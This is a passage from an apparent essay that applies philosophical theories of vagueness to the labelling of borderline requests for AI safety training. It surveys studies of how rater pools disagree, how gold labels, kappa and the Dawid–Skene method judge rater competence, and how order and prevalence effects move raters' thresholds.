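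The theory also explains why a forced choice can be hard for a well-informed rater. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a speaker who has only two vague signals, a hoot and a yelp, to tell her partner she has found a fruit tree. Sometimes both signals are almost equally likely to mislead. Knowing what her partner would conclude from each signal would then help her choose, but more facts about the tree wouldn't. Similarly, a rater who can't decide how to label request 5 may gain more from learning how the developer will use the label than from learning more about Martin.

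MacFarlane argues that such decisions don't give a word a special technical meaning. It would be odd to say that an apple counts as medium for sorting purposes but isn't really medium. Yet someone who says that request 6 counts as safe for training purposes can still sensibly ask whether it is really safe. This may be because people suspect the developer of overlooking facts about Martin, or because they are less willing to let a decision settle what is harmful than what size an apple is.

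### Could enough data reveal the line?

Kerr and Scharp think Williamson was too quick to call the line unknowable, since companies now collect huge amounts of data about how people use words. They propose technological epistemicism, the view that vagueness is ignorance that better data and better AI systems can reduce. They imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". Someone unsure whether a wall is mauve points a phone at it, and the app labels it lavender.

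In Kerr and Scharp's realistic example, botanists already know a plant's genetics and biochemistry, but nobody knows whether it is an orchid. An algorithm trained on experts' labels classifies it as one, and Kerr and Scharp conclude that "orchid" has become less vague. But they stipulate at the start that the plant is in fact an orchid. The example shows how a classifier might reveal a hidden fact about a word, but it doesn't show that every borderline case has such a fact.

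Developers build safety classifiers in much the same way, so the proposal is easy to test on the two invented pools. If the app used the majority's line, "harmful" would start at request 6 with data from pool A and at request 5 with data from pool B. If it weighted the pools equally, exactly 50% would call request 5 harmful. Someone would have to choose whose usage counts before using the data to draw the line, but the data was supposed to settle that dispute.

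Even complete data about every speaker wouldn't explain why the frequency of a usage should determine a word's meaning. If 37% of all English speakers call request 5 harmful, we can conclude that it isn't harmful only by assuming that a majority is needed, which Williamson denies. A classifier doesn't supply a rule for getting from frequency to meaning either. Égré notes that its decisions depend on a probability threshold, and that the choice of threshold depends partly on what is useful. A threshold chosen this way can't show what the word already meant.

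Kerr and Scharp reply to Williamson that linguists build theories of meaning from a narrower range of evidence, mainly speakers' judgements about which sentences contradict, entail or mean the same as one another. Broad patterns of classification matter too, but a few different judgements at the margins wouldn't change a word's meaning. This is a good answer to Williamson's argument from luck, because it would make the line more stable than he supposes, but it also makes the line harder to find. Pools A and B agree that nothing is both harmful and safe, and their majorities agree on nine of the ten requests. If small differences at the margins don't affect meaning, it is hard to see how they could show whether harm begins at request 5 or request 6.

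A more modest version of the proposal survives these objections. Kerr and Scharp favour pluralism, the view that a single word can have borderline cases of several kinds, and they don't claim to know that technological epistemicism is true. Better data would settle some of these cases, but others would remain open because usage or the world itself is indeterminate. For example, data about wartime posts could show that speakers used the Amharic equivalent of "woyane" for all Tigrayans. A rater would then know what such a post meant, but might still be unsure whether it was dehumanising.

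They also predict that people will want reasons before they trust an AI system's verdict about a word. Martin would want a different kind of reason than someone asking about a wall would. If he learned that most people don't call such jokes harmful, he would know how people use the word, but not why he should have to put up with the joke.

### Whether moral vagueness is different

In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) asks what theories of vagueness imply for moral words. He suggests that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Saving your friend instead of thirteen strangers might be a borderline case of a permissible action.

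If there is a hidden line, there are moral facts that nobody could discover. Someone who has promised to be punctual would have to spend up to some exact number of cents on a taxi to arrive on time, but no amount of reflection would reveal the number. Some philosophers reject such facts because they think a moral fact must be able to guide action.

A hidden line would also mean that one more colleague in the audience could turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Dougherty argues that such a small difference can't matter very much, so people may have to attach less importance to the distinction between permissible and wrong actions. If the same is true of harm, a rater who places the line one colleague too high or too low has made only a minor mistake.

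Moral epistemicists have one advantage, though. If moral distinctions are part of the world, as differences between natural kinds may be, they could determine a precise line even if usage alone doesn't. Dougherty compares this to "orangutan", which may refer to a biological group whose exact limits nobody knows. Everyone could then be wrong about request 5, and we couldn't find the mistake just from data about how people use "harmful".

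Dougherty also doubts theories that locate vagueness in language. Someone who can't decide whether a reddish-orange patch is red can stop worrying after learning that the conventions for "red" leave it open. But someone who has to decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week embryo still faces a dilemma after learning that the conventions for "permissible" leave that case open.

Request 6 is more like the embryo than the patch, because the chatbot must respond even if English leaves open whether the joke is harmful, and Martin has an interest in what it does. A developer can therefore separate two questions that a single label combines. It can accept that "harmful" doesn't settle the case and then ask whether writing such jokes is a good policy, given what they do for the person asking and how they may hurt Martin. Some answers are better than others, although "good policy" has borderline cases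 too.

Dougherty adds that if several precise boundaries for a moral word are equally admissible, none of them has a special claim to be the right one. But the cases that fall inside all of them arguably have special moral importance. In the table, these are requests 8 to 10. So a developer that lets users set their own standards has a reason to refuse those requests for everybody.

### Labels that are wrong wherever the line is

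Claims can be logically connected even when each is unsettled. Fine calls these relations penumbral connections and gives the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. It is unsettled whether the blob is pink or whether it is red, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the two words precise would allow both to apply.

Comparisons also create connections between cases. MacFarlane observes that if one thing is large and a second is larger, the second is also large. Similarly, if request 6 is more harmful than request 5, a rater may call both harmful, both safe, or only request 6 harmful, but she can't call request 5 harmful and request 6 safe.

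This rules out most ways to label the series. Ten yes-or-no labels allow 1,024 combinations, and all but 11 label some request "harmful" and a crueller one "safe". If requests 1 to 4 are clearly safe and requests 8 to 10 clearly harmful, 4 combinations remain, one for each column of the table. A developer can therefore detect some errors without knowing where the line is, which is useful for testing raters.

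The connection holds only when one request is more harmful overall than the other. Égré points out that people can also differ over which features matter for a vague word and how to weigh them. People may not agree on whether a very cruel joke for one friend is more harmful than a mild joke for the whole company, so a rater can label either one "harmful" and the other "safe".

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and MacFarlane all have reason to reject a labelling that marks request 5 as harmful and request 6 as safe. Contextualists can allow an exception. If the standard for "harmful" became more lenient between Monday and Tuesday, a rater could correctly call request 5 harmful on Monday and request 6 safe on Tuesday. A developer that wants a single standard would still have to reject one of the labels. A dataset can contain the same contradiction even if every rater is consistent, as in the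 earlier example of changing trios.

Penumbral connections also show why a soft label isn't a degree of truth. Some logicians give borderline claims truth values between 0 and 1, and give "A and B" the lower of the two values. Suppose "request 5 is harmful" and "request 6 is safe" each have the value 0.37 because 37% of the raters in pool A accept each claim. Their combination would then also be 0.37 true, although it describes an impossible labelling. Counting the raters who accept both claims gives the correct result, which is zero.

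### What would change if the dispute were settled

A developer could accept any of these theories and still label the clear cases in the usual way, keep its labels consistent and find out the relevant facts before calling a case borderline. It would also have to choose where to draw the line, because epistemicists think no one can know where the line is, and their main opponents think there is no single line.

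The theories differ over what a developer gains by consulting more people. If there is a hidden fact, a large panel might provide evidence about it, although nobody could check how reliable the panel was on borderline cases. If there is no such fact, the panel can still show what people want or decide on their behalf, but Condorcet's argument no longer applies. The theories also differ over dissent. If a rater disagrees with an epistemicist about request 5, the epistemicist can say that one of them is wrong, while Wright can accept that neither is.

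It is hard to think of a finding that would settle the matter. If raters who disagree about request 5 talk it over and end up agreeing, an epistemicist can say that they may have moved closer to the truth, and MacFarlane can say that they have adopted a common plan. If the share of people calling a request harmful rises smoothly along the series, that fits hidden lines, open meanings and differing personal standards equally well. An experiment could test whether raters lose confidence when they learn that a case is borderline. If they didn't, the ferry objection to permissive views would be weaker, but the experiment wouldn't show whether their reaction is justified.

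Égré argues that the best description of vague words combines open meanings with ignorance, and Kerr and Scharp's pluralism supports a similar view. If they are right, better information may settle some of the cases that divide raters, while others need a decision. A developer that has gathered the facts about request 6 and still finds it borderline can say that it has decided to treat such jokes as harmful and explain why, but it shouldn't claim to have discovered that the joke is harmful.

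## How far do different rater pools draw different lines?

Pools A and B are invented, as is the one-request gap between their average thresholds. If the gap between real pools is much smaller, a developer could recruit almost anyone and get nearly the same labels. Researchers have compared how severely groups of raters judge on average and counted the labels that change when one group replaces another. Much of this work comes from overlapping teams at Google, so it provides less independent evidence than the same number of studies by separate teams would.

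### Collecting enough ratings to compare groups

When only three people rate an item, their disagreement can't show whether their groups disagree or only the three individuals do. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore collected many more ratings per item than usual. The items were conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In the larger collection, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller one, 123 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity.

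They then removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, some for finishing suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. But a sincere rater with an extreme threshold could also label every conversation the same way, so removing such raters may make a pool look more uniform than it is.

Comparisons of agreement within groups also depend on the measure. In this dataset, Latino raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did by one measure, but White raters agreed most by two others.

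### Differences between group averages

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied the same approach to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model made from it. The researchers favoured pairs that had divided an earlier group of trained raters, so the dataset has many borderline cases. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, generation and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was low at 0.24.

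The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scored an image as more harmful than a rater from the second group did. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Black and White raters differed more in their own reactions than any other two ethnic groups did, but knowing only two raters' ethnicities would barely help someone predict which of them would give the higher score.

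The gap was smaller when the question asked about harm to others instead of harm to the raters themselves. *Just a strange pic*, which analyses the same ratings, reports averages on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. A developer may therefore find less difference between its rater pools if it asks raters to predict other people's reactions instead of reporting their own.

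The researchers tested whether women gave higher scores because many of the images sexualised women. They removed 350 sexual and gender-related images and again compared how far each sex's answers to the two questions differed. The contrast between women and men barely changed, so a reaction to pictures of women isn't the only reason women's answers differ in this dataset.

Groups defined by both age and ethnicity were sometimes more cohesive than groups defined by one trait. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women and for Generation Z, but about 1.4 for Black raters from Generation Z and 1.3 for Black millennials. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only these two groups and Black raters as a whole clearly stood out. A pool balanced separately by age and by ethnicity could still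 contain very few young Black raters.

### What the request explains and what the rater explains

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied written requests, with a focus on borderline cases. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 starting prompts in 11 versions, from completely benign to clearly harmful. The researchers chose 150 of these versions, nearly two thirds of them from the three middle levels, and 100 Americans rated every one from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the scale to fairly near the harmful end.

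The researchers tested how well a prompt's content and a rater's traits predicted the scores. Content explained 27.3% of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and relatively low scores to those involving psychological or social harm. These low scores matter for Martin because the harm he faces is mainly psychological and social.

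Rater traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. People who used social media more often or had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Ethnicity, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict scores on their own. The result for ethnicity seems to conflict with DIVE, but DIVE used images, many of them about bias, and had over six times as many raters.

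Li and colleagues point out that these percentages can't be large, because most of the variation is between prompts. Everyone scores a question about the weather lower than a question about trafficking, and the raters' characteristics don't help explain that gap. A fairer test of whether group membership matters would look only at the differences between raters.

### Country values and demographics

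Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, ran this test on eight datasets. They had searched more than 1,000 records and found only these eight that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. For scores on a scale, their model has this form:

H(i, j) = β₀ + g(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

Here H(i, j) is rater i's score for item j, and β₀ is a common starting level. The term v(j) is how harmful the item seems to raters in general, u(i) is how severe the rater is in general, g(i) is the average effect of the rater's group, and e(i, j) is what remains. The researchers first fitted the model without g(i), then added it and measured how much the variance of u(i) fell, to see how much of the difference in raters' general severity their group explains.

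They grouped raters in two ways, by demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and by cultural zone. The zones come from the World Values Survey, which places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with survival to self-expression. The datasets include DIVE and the larger DICES collection. In PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), about 1,300 people from more than ten countries rated their own conversations with chatbots. D3 covers offensive comments, and CulturalFrames covers stereotypes in images.

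| Dataset | Variance between raters explained by demographics | By cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| DICES, larger collection | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Average of all eight | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Zones and demographic groups did about equally well on average, and zones improved the predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets. But the average for zones depends heavily on CulturalFrames, without which it would be 3.2%. People from each culture rated a different set of images in that dataset, so some of its 18.4% may come from the images rather than the people. D3 didn't record ethnicity, which may explain why demographics did so badly there.

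About 95% of the variation in severity is between people in the same group, but the remaining 5% can still change a borderline label. In a pool drawn half from A and half from B, knowing which one each rater came from would explain 10% of the variance in thresholds. If it explained 5%, the average thresholds of A and B would be about 0.7 of a request apart instead of 1. With averages of 5.5 and 4.8, 37% of one pool and 55% of the other would call request 5 harmful, so their majorities would still disagree.

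### How often the label flips

Rastogi and colleagues looked for such flips by simulation. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and used each set's average to label the image safe or unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images whose two labels differed in at least half the draws. In each of three categories, women marked 9 to 14 images unsafe that men marked safe, for a total of 3–4% of the whole set. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each marked 24 to 28 of the 450 images about bias (5–6%) unsafe when other raters marked them safe.

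Repeating the draw doesn't remove every effect of chance. Each image had about 32 ratings, with only about six from any one ethnic group, so the simulation kept drawing from the same six people. A different six might have judged the image differently. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because it includes more people and nearly all the flips went in one direction.

Saakyan and colleagues combined the cultural zones into four quadrants of the values map and counted the items that a majority of exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. Such items made up 13.9% of DIVE, 13.1% of the larger DICES collection and 10.9% of D3. In one D3 comment, the writer asks how many more decades the Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries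 did.

The figure of about 10% depends on a lenient test. On a graded scale, any score above completely safe usually counted as a vote for "unsafe", and a quadrant needed only three raters. If three people in one quadrant voted two to one for "unsafe" and three in the only other quadrant all voted "safe", the estimated probability of a real split would be 0.64, above the cut-off of 0.5. But two groups of three raters, both drawn from pool A, would have a 20% chance of showing a "cultural" difference on request 5. The larger datasets usually had more raters per item, which reduces this problem. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share of items counted as split fell to about 3%.

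The raters in DICES came from only two quadrants. Those from the more traditional and survival-oriented quadrant marked 107 items unsafe that the other group did not, while the reverse was true of 23 items. Chance alone can't easily explain this imbalance, because two groups with the same views would have produced roughly equal numbers.

All these rates come from collections chosen to be provocative or difficult. If 5% of a chatbot's ordinary requests were as hard as these, and switching rater pools changed the label on 10% of those hard requests, the switch would affect 5 in every 1,000 ordinary requests.

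### Groups or individuals?

Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that demographic groups are not the best predictors of how raters label. They cite Jiang and colleagues (2025) and Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who found that raters' individual behaviour predicted labels better than their demographic group, and Davani and colleagues (2024), who found the same for moral values. The earlier jury-learning experiment is consistent with this, since group membership accounted for less than a third of its improvement over a standard classifier.

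Li and colleagues tested how much a person's past scores help several language models predict that person's scores for 50 unseen prompts. Without any examples, GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 26.3 points out of 100. Providing the average scores for 100 other prompts reduced the error only slightly, to 25.4, while providing the person's own scores for those prompts reduced it to 19.6. GPT-5 performed about as well, with an error of 25.6 using averages and 19.5 using personal scores. With a written summary of the person's values, based on their scores, GPT-4.1's error was 23.3, so the summary lost much of the useful information.

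Part of the improvement may reflect how people use the rating scale more than what they value. Someone who never scores anything above 60 is easier to predict after 100 examples, even if she would draw the line between safe and harmful in the same place as everyone else. The experiment shows stable differences between people, but not whether they draw the line in different places or just use the scale differently.

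Group membership can be a poor guide to one rater and still affect the line a model learns from a large dataset. With only three raters, who they are as individuals matters more than their group. But when hundreds of people from one pool each label a few similar requests, their individual differences largely cancel out, while any difference between that pool's average and another's remains. A developer can also learn group membership before hiring anyone, whereas individual scores are available only after people have started work, and a values survey costs money.

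In two studies, asking small models to imitate several rater pools was a poor substitute for recruiting them. Rastogi and colleagues told a small version of Google's Gemma model to judge images as members of particular groups. The correlation between its scores and the groups' scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. Saakyan and colleagues tried four models on text, and none reliably did better than always answering "unsafe" on D3, the only dataset in that test with raters from all four quadrants. Larger models might still imitate the pools better. Trained models did somewhat better at finding comments that would divide the quadrants, which could help a developer decide where to spend money on human ratings.

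### Telling a threshold from an interpretation

When pools disagree, the developer needs to know why before choosing between their labels. If two raters differ only in threshold, they rank the requests in the same order, and the stricter rater flags everything the other flags, plus some milder cases. If they interpret "harmful" differently, each may flag requests that the other passes. A rater thinking of Martin's feelings could reject a private joke about his divorce but accept a public one about errors in his figures, while a rater thinking of his career could do the reverse. Careless mistakes also produce disagreement in both directions, but they usually don't recur when the same person sees the request again.

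By this test, women and men in DIVE seem to differ largely in threshold. Women flagged more images in every category, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Latino raters differed mainly on images about bias, while Black and South Asian raters differed on other categories too, so a single shift in threshold describes the ethnic differences less well.

The average effects in the cultural study can't show whether groups flag different items, because the term g(i) measures only how severe a group is overall. Two groups that flagged equal numbers of completely different items would have the same g(i). Li and colleagues allowed for this possibility by testing whether particular traits changed how much weight raters gave to particular kinds of harm. Political affiliation and ethnicity, for example, affected the weight given to child harm. The effects were statistically significant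 but small.

In *Paved with True Intents*, six raters relabelled prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The raters were all students in their early twenties with similar training, yet their agreement with one another reached a kappa of only 0.55. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale, which could mean that the students ranked the prompts similarly but set slightly different thresholds, or that each student rated a little inconsistently. Even a one-point difference can change the binary label, because the two middle points are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful".

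By contrast, the students disagreed with the original dataset in both directions, changing 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the changes. Many of the prompts hid a request inside a story or a role-play, and safe-to-harmful changes were more common among these adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). The researchers suggest that the disguises misled automated labelling more than they misled people. If so, many of the changed labels reflect a different understanding of what the user wanted.

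### Asking raters for their reasons

The raters in DIVE could explain their scores, and *Just a strange pic* analyses the 5,372 comments they left. Some raters had judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. For example, one rater wrote that the prompt was racist and the picture less so. A score based on the prompt is an error in the task, even if the rater's opinion of the prompt is reasonable.

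Other comments revealed differences that the researchers hadn't planned for. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a flaw in the drawing, while another thought the distortion in a different image showed pain. The task didn't cover image quality, so neither rater had broken a rule. A rater who mistook red paint for blood would have made a factual mistake. When an image contained both nudity and a stereotype, some raters seemed to attend only to the nudity. In the scores alone, all of these differences would look like disagreement about harm.

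A third of the raters left no comments, while 14% left more than 20 each, so the comments represent some raters much better than others. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the moral concerns in the comments, but it did poorly when they checked it against trained human coders. Their findings about which concerns accompany disagreement are therefore much less reliable than the comments themselves.

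### Inferring the rules a rater follows

Oesterling and colleagues worry that raters' explanations may be rationalisations, so they try to infer each rater's rules from the labels instead. For one dataset, they listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used a program to mark which of them each text contained. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present, and another applies rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions X and Y". Both classify a text as safe unless some concept counts against it.

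To test the method, the researchers gave GPT-4o two invented policies. "Alice" treated weapons as acceptable and "Bob" treated drugs as acceptable. The method correctly found that Alice's labels depended on drug-related concepts and Bob's on weapon-related ones. Across five AI raters and two datasets, the simple models reproduced 71–83% of the labels.

The choice of model can also affect the labels. Each pair of the same AI raters disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if people relabelled the BeaverTails data. This assumes that human raters disagree at least as much as the models do, which the researchers did not check by collecting new human labels. A clear policy, which BeaverTails lacks, might remove many of the disagreements.

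The researchers then applied the method to the smaller DICES collection and compared each person's rules with those inferred from experts' labels. Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user was abusive, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others marked conversations unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or asked a follow-up question about a dangerous topic. The instructions didn't cover the last two cases. A developer could correct the first group of raters by explaining the task again, but would have to decide on a policy before correcting the others.

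Rater groups differed in similar ways. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied with friendly talk about Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. Perhaps only the millennials counted encouraging a false belief as harm, which would be a difference in interpretation. Or both groups may have counted it as harm, but the older raters thought this case was too minor to flag, which would be a difference in threshold.

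These explanations are hard to distinguish with this method because it treats each concept as either present or absent. Requests 5 and 6 might both contain "joke", "colleague" and "mistake at work", but that list wouldn't show that one joke is a little crueller. Two raters with different thresholds would seem to follow different rules, or one of them would seem inconsistent. The method is better for finding a misunderstood task or a gap in the instructions than for finding where raters draw the line in a graded series. To find that line, a developer would need to show raters a series like the one about Martin more than once.

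### One pool's line can move

Even if the same people rate everything, where they draw the line may depend on what they have just seen. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, showed people coloured squares that changed gradually from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People stopped using the first colour's name earlier than expected, as if each small step away from the start stood out. Contextualists would expect the opposite, with a rater answering "safe" for longer when she works from safe examples towards harmful ones than when she works back. This early switching disappeared when people matched colours without naming them, which suggests that it came from how they applied the words.

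If raters judged harm the way they judge colour, someone going from the least to the most harmful request might start answering "harmful" at request 5, while someone going the other way might already answer "safe" at request 6. If the order is randomised, a rating can still depend on the previous item, but the effect won't always push the same request in the same direction. Rastogi and colleagues randomised the order of the images in DIVE, whereas the students in *Paved with True Intents* saw their prompts in the order of the original dataset.

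Where raters draw the line can also depend on the proportion of clear cases they see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them or paying them to be consistent didn't prevent this. The researchers found similar shifts when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare.

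A successful safety project could create the same conditions. As its chatbot improves, raters see fewer clearly harmful answers and may begin to flag milder ones. If that lowered pool A's average threshold from 5.5 to 4.5, pool A would produce pool B's labels with the same raters. Conversely, people who rate a collection full of provocative material may become more lenient than they would be with ordinary conversations. Most of the datasets described here are full of such material.

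Feedback may reverse the effect. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that people who were told after each answer whether they were right became less likely to report a rare category. Raters who are constantly corrected could therefore drift in the opposite direction from raters who work for weeks without correction. Dots have a measurable colour, though, and judging a conversation takes more thought, so safety raters may behave differently and would need to be tested. A developer could mix the same 50 borderline requests into every month's work and see whether the share labelled "harmful" changes.

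### From different labels to different refusals

These label differences alone don't show how much a trained chatbot would change, because later steps, such as the cut-offs and training settings discussed earlier, can enlarge or remove a difference between pools.

A direct experiment would have two pools label the same requests, in the same randomised order and under the same guideline, and then train otherwise identical models on each pool's labels. It would also need two separate samples from the same pool, because any two groups of people produce somewhat different labels. Each set of labels would need several training runs, because training also involves chance. The researchers would then test every model on new series of requests like the one about Martin and record where it starts to refuse. The effect of choosing a pool would be how much more the models differ between pools than between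 two samples of the same pool. Repeating the experiment with a much more detailed guideline would show how much of that effect a written policy could remove.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. In *Paved with True Intents*, they trained a safety classifier twice on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the students' labels, and kept the rest of the training the same. Its average F1 score on held-out tests was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Two classifiers can have almost the same F1 while flagging different prompts, so this small difference doesn't show how much the students' labels changed which prompts were flagged.

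*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* came closer to comparing rater pools. It collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned language models on the preferences of different social groups, and the resulting models behaved differently. But the study measured qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, so it doesn't show where in a graded series of requests a model begins to refuse.

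## How can a rater's competence be tested and justified?

A developer that trains a model on a rater's labels should be able to say why it trusts her. It can compare her labels with correct ones, which is easy for request 10. It can't do this for request 5 without already knowing the right answer, and it hired raters because it didn't know. If it gets the answer from other raters, it has to test their competence too.

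Philosophers call a similar difficulty about moral experts the credentials problem. People who can already answer a hard moral question don't need an expert, and people who can't answer it can't judge an expert's advice, so they can't tell who the experts are. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but nothing that happens after the joke about Martin provides a similar check. Even if the joke upsets him, raters who all expected that can still disagree about whether it makes the request harmful.

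The difficulty is smaller when raters serve as proxies for the developer's own judgment, because the developer can judge any request itself and only lacks the time to judge them all. It is greatest when the developer wants evidence it couldn't get by itself.

### Hume's good judges

The philosopher David Hume faced a similar problem in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where he wanted a rule for reconciling people's different reactions to art. His standard of taste was the shared verdict of good judges. A good judge, he thought, perceives fine details, has practice, has compared many works, is free from prejudice and has good sense.

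Critics accuse Hume of arguing in a circle, since we may be able to recognise good judges only by their liking for good art. He had an answer for at least one of the qualities that make a good judge. In a story he takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that both men could taste what others missed, but not how good the wine was.

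Developers can test some of these qualities in the same way. If a rater recognises "Clean the cockroaches" as a call for violence, developers can confirm that reading from wartime records. They can test for prejudice by replacing "Martin" with a name from another ethnic group and seeing whether the rater's label changes, provided that the joke doesn't play on a stereotype. But Hume admitted that good judges can disagree without either being at fault, because of their temperaments or the customs of their countries, so two raters with all five qualities may still label request 5 differently.

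### Gold labels

A developer can mix requests it has already labelled into a rater's work and count how often her labels match. These gold labels measure agreement with whoever set them. On request 10 they are a good test of attention, because a rater who calls it safe has probably misread it. On borderline requests they test whether she judges harm the way the developer does.

Suppose the developer draws its own line between requests 5 and 6, uses all ten requests as gold items, and dismisses any rater who gets more than one wrong. Only raters with thresholds between 4 and 7 remain, which is 58% of pool B. Before the test, 63% of pool B called request 5 harmful, but only 45% of those who pass do. The test has removed enough strict raters from this stricter pool to change the majority's answer on request 5 to the developer's.

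If the developer sets gold labels only for requests 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, 83% of pool B passes, and a majority of those raters (57%) still call request 5 harmful. Most of the raters who fail object to request 3, so the developer has already made a small decision about acceptable thresholds by treating that request as a clear case.

Raters who learn from gold labels which answers the developer marked wrong can also start answering as the developer would, to keep their jobs. This is useful if their role is to apply the developer's standard, but it means their answers are no longer independent opinions.

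### Agreement between raters

Without gold labels, a developer can check whether raters agree with one another. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In pool A, the rater with a threshold of 4.8 calls six of the ten requests harmful, and the rater with a threshold of 6.3 calls four harmful. They agree on eight, so pₒ is 0.8. By chance, both would say "harmful" with probability 0.6 × 0.4 and both would say "safe" with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so pₑ is 0.48. Kappa is 0.32 / 0.52, or 0.62.

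If the developer tests the same two people only on requests 4 to 7, they agree on half of them and kappa falls to 0.20, although the raters are as competent as before. A low kappa may therefore mean only that a project collected many borderline items, and a difference in kappa between two projects can reflect their items more than their raters.

A high kappa can mislead as well, since raters can share a mistake just as models can.

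### Estimating error rates without correct answers

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's errors when nobody knows the correct labels. The method first gives every item its majority label. It then treats those labels as correct and counts how often each rater calls safe items harmful and harmful items safe. Next, it recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing. Two careful raters can therefore outweigh three careless ones, which is impossible in a simple majority vote.

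The same loop can make a well-informed minority look incompetent. Suppose five raters label 100 posts and agree, apart from occasional slips, that 40 are harmful and 40 are safe. The other 20 contain a coded slur that only two of the raters recognise, so each of these posts gets three votes for "safe" and two for "harmful". The first round marks all 20 as safe, which brings the total of safe posts to 60. Since the two informed raters called 20 of those 60 harmful, their estimated false-alarm rate is about 33%.

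Suppose that all the other error rates are 2%. If the method gave all five raters the same 2% error rate, the odds that a post with the slur is safe would be about 74 to 1. With the new estimate for the two dissenters, the odds rise to about 20,000 to 1. The method therefore rates the most knowledgeable raters as the least competent and assigns a probability of nearly 100% to the wrong answer.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that raters err independently. If the two dissenters had each made 20 random errors among 60 safe posts, they would have overlapped on about 7, but they agreed on all 20. A developer can find such a group by checking which raters dissent on the same items, and can then ask its members what they saw. The method also assumes that every item has one true label. A rater with a lower threshold for harm than the others will therefore appear to make many false alarms,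 even if she differs from them in no other way.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking a rater the same question twice tests their consistency, even when nobody knows the right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should use such checks before they decide how to combine ratings. Methods like Dawid and Skene's assume that each rater has an underlying preference. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random.

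Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types and would handle each differently. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. The researchers would exclude these ratings or give them less weight. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever she happens to notice, and here they would ask better questions. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a rater's failure to read it properly, so they would repair the task or screen raters. A genuine preference reflects something the rater values, though she may still be making up her mind. The researchers would train on genuine preferences, including conflicting ones.

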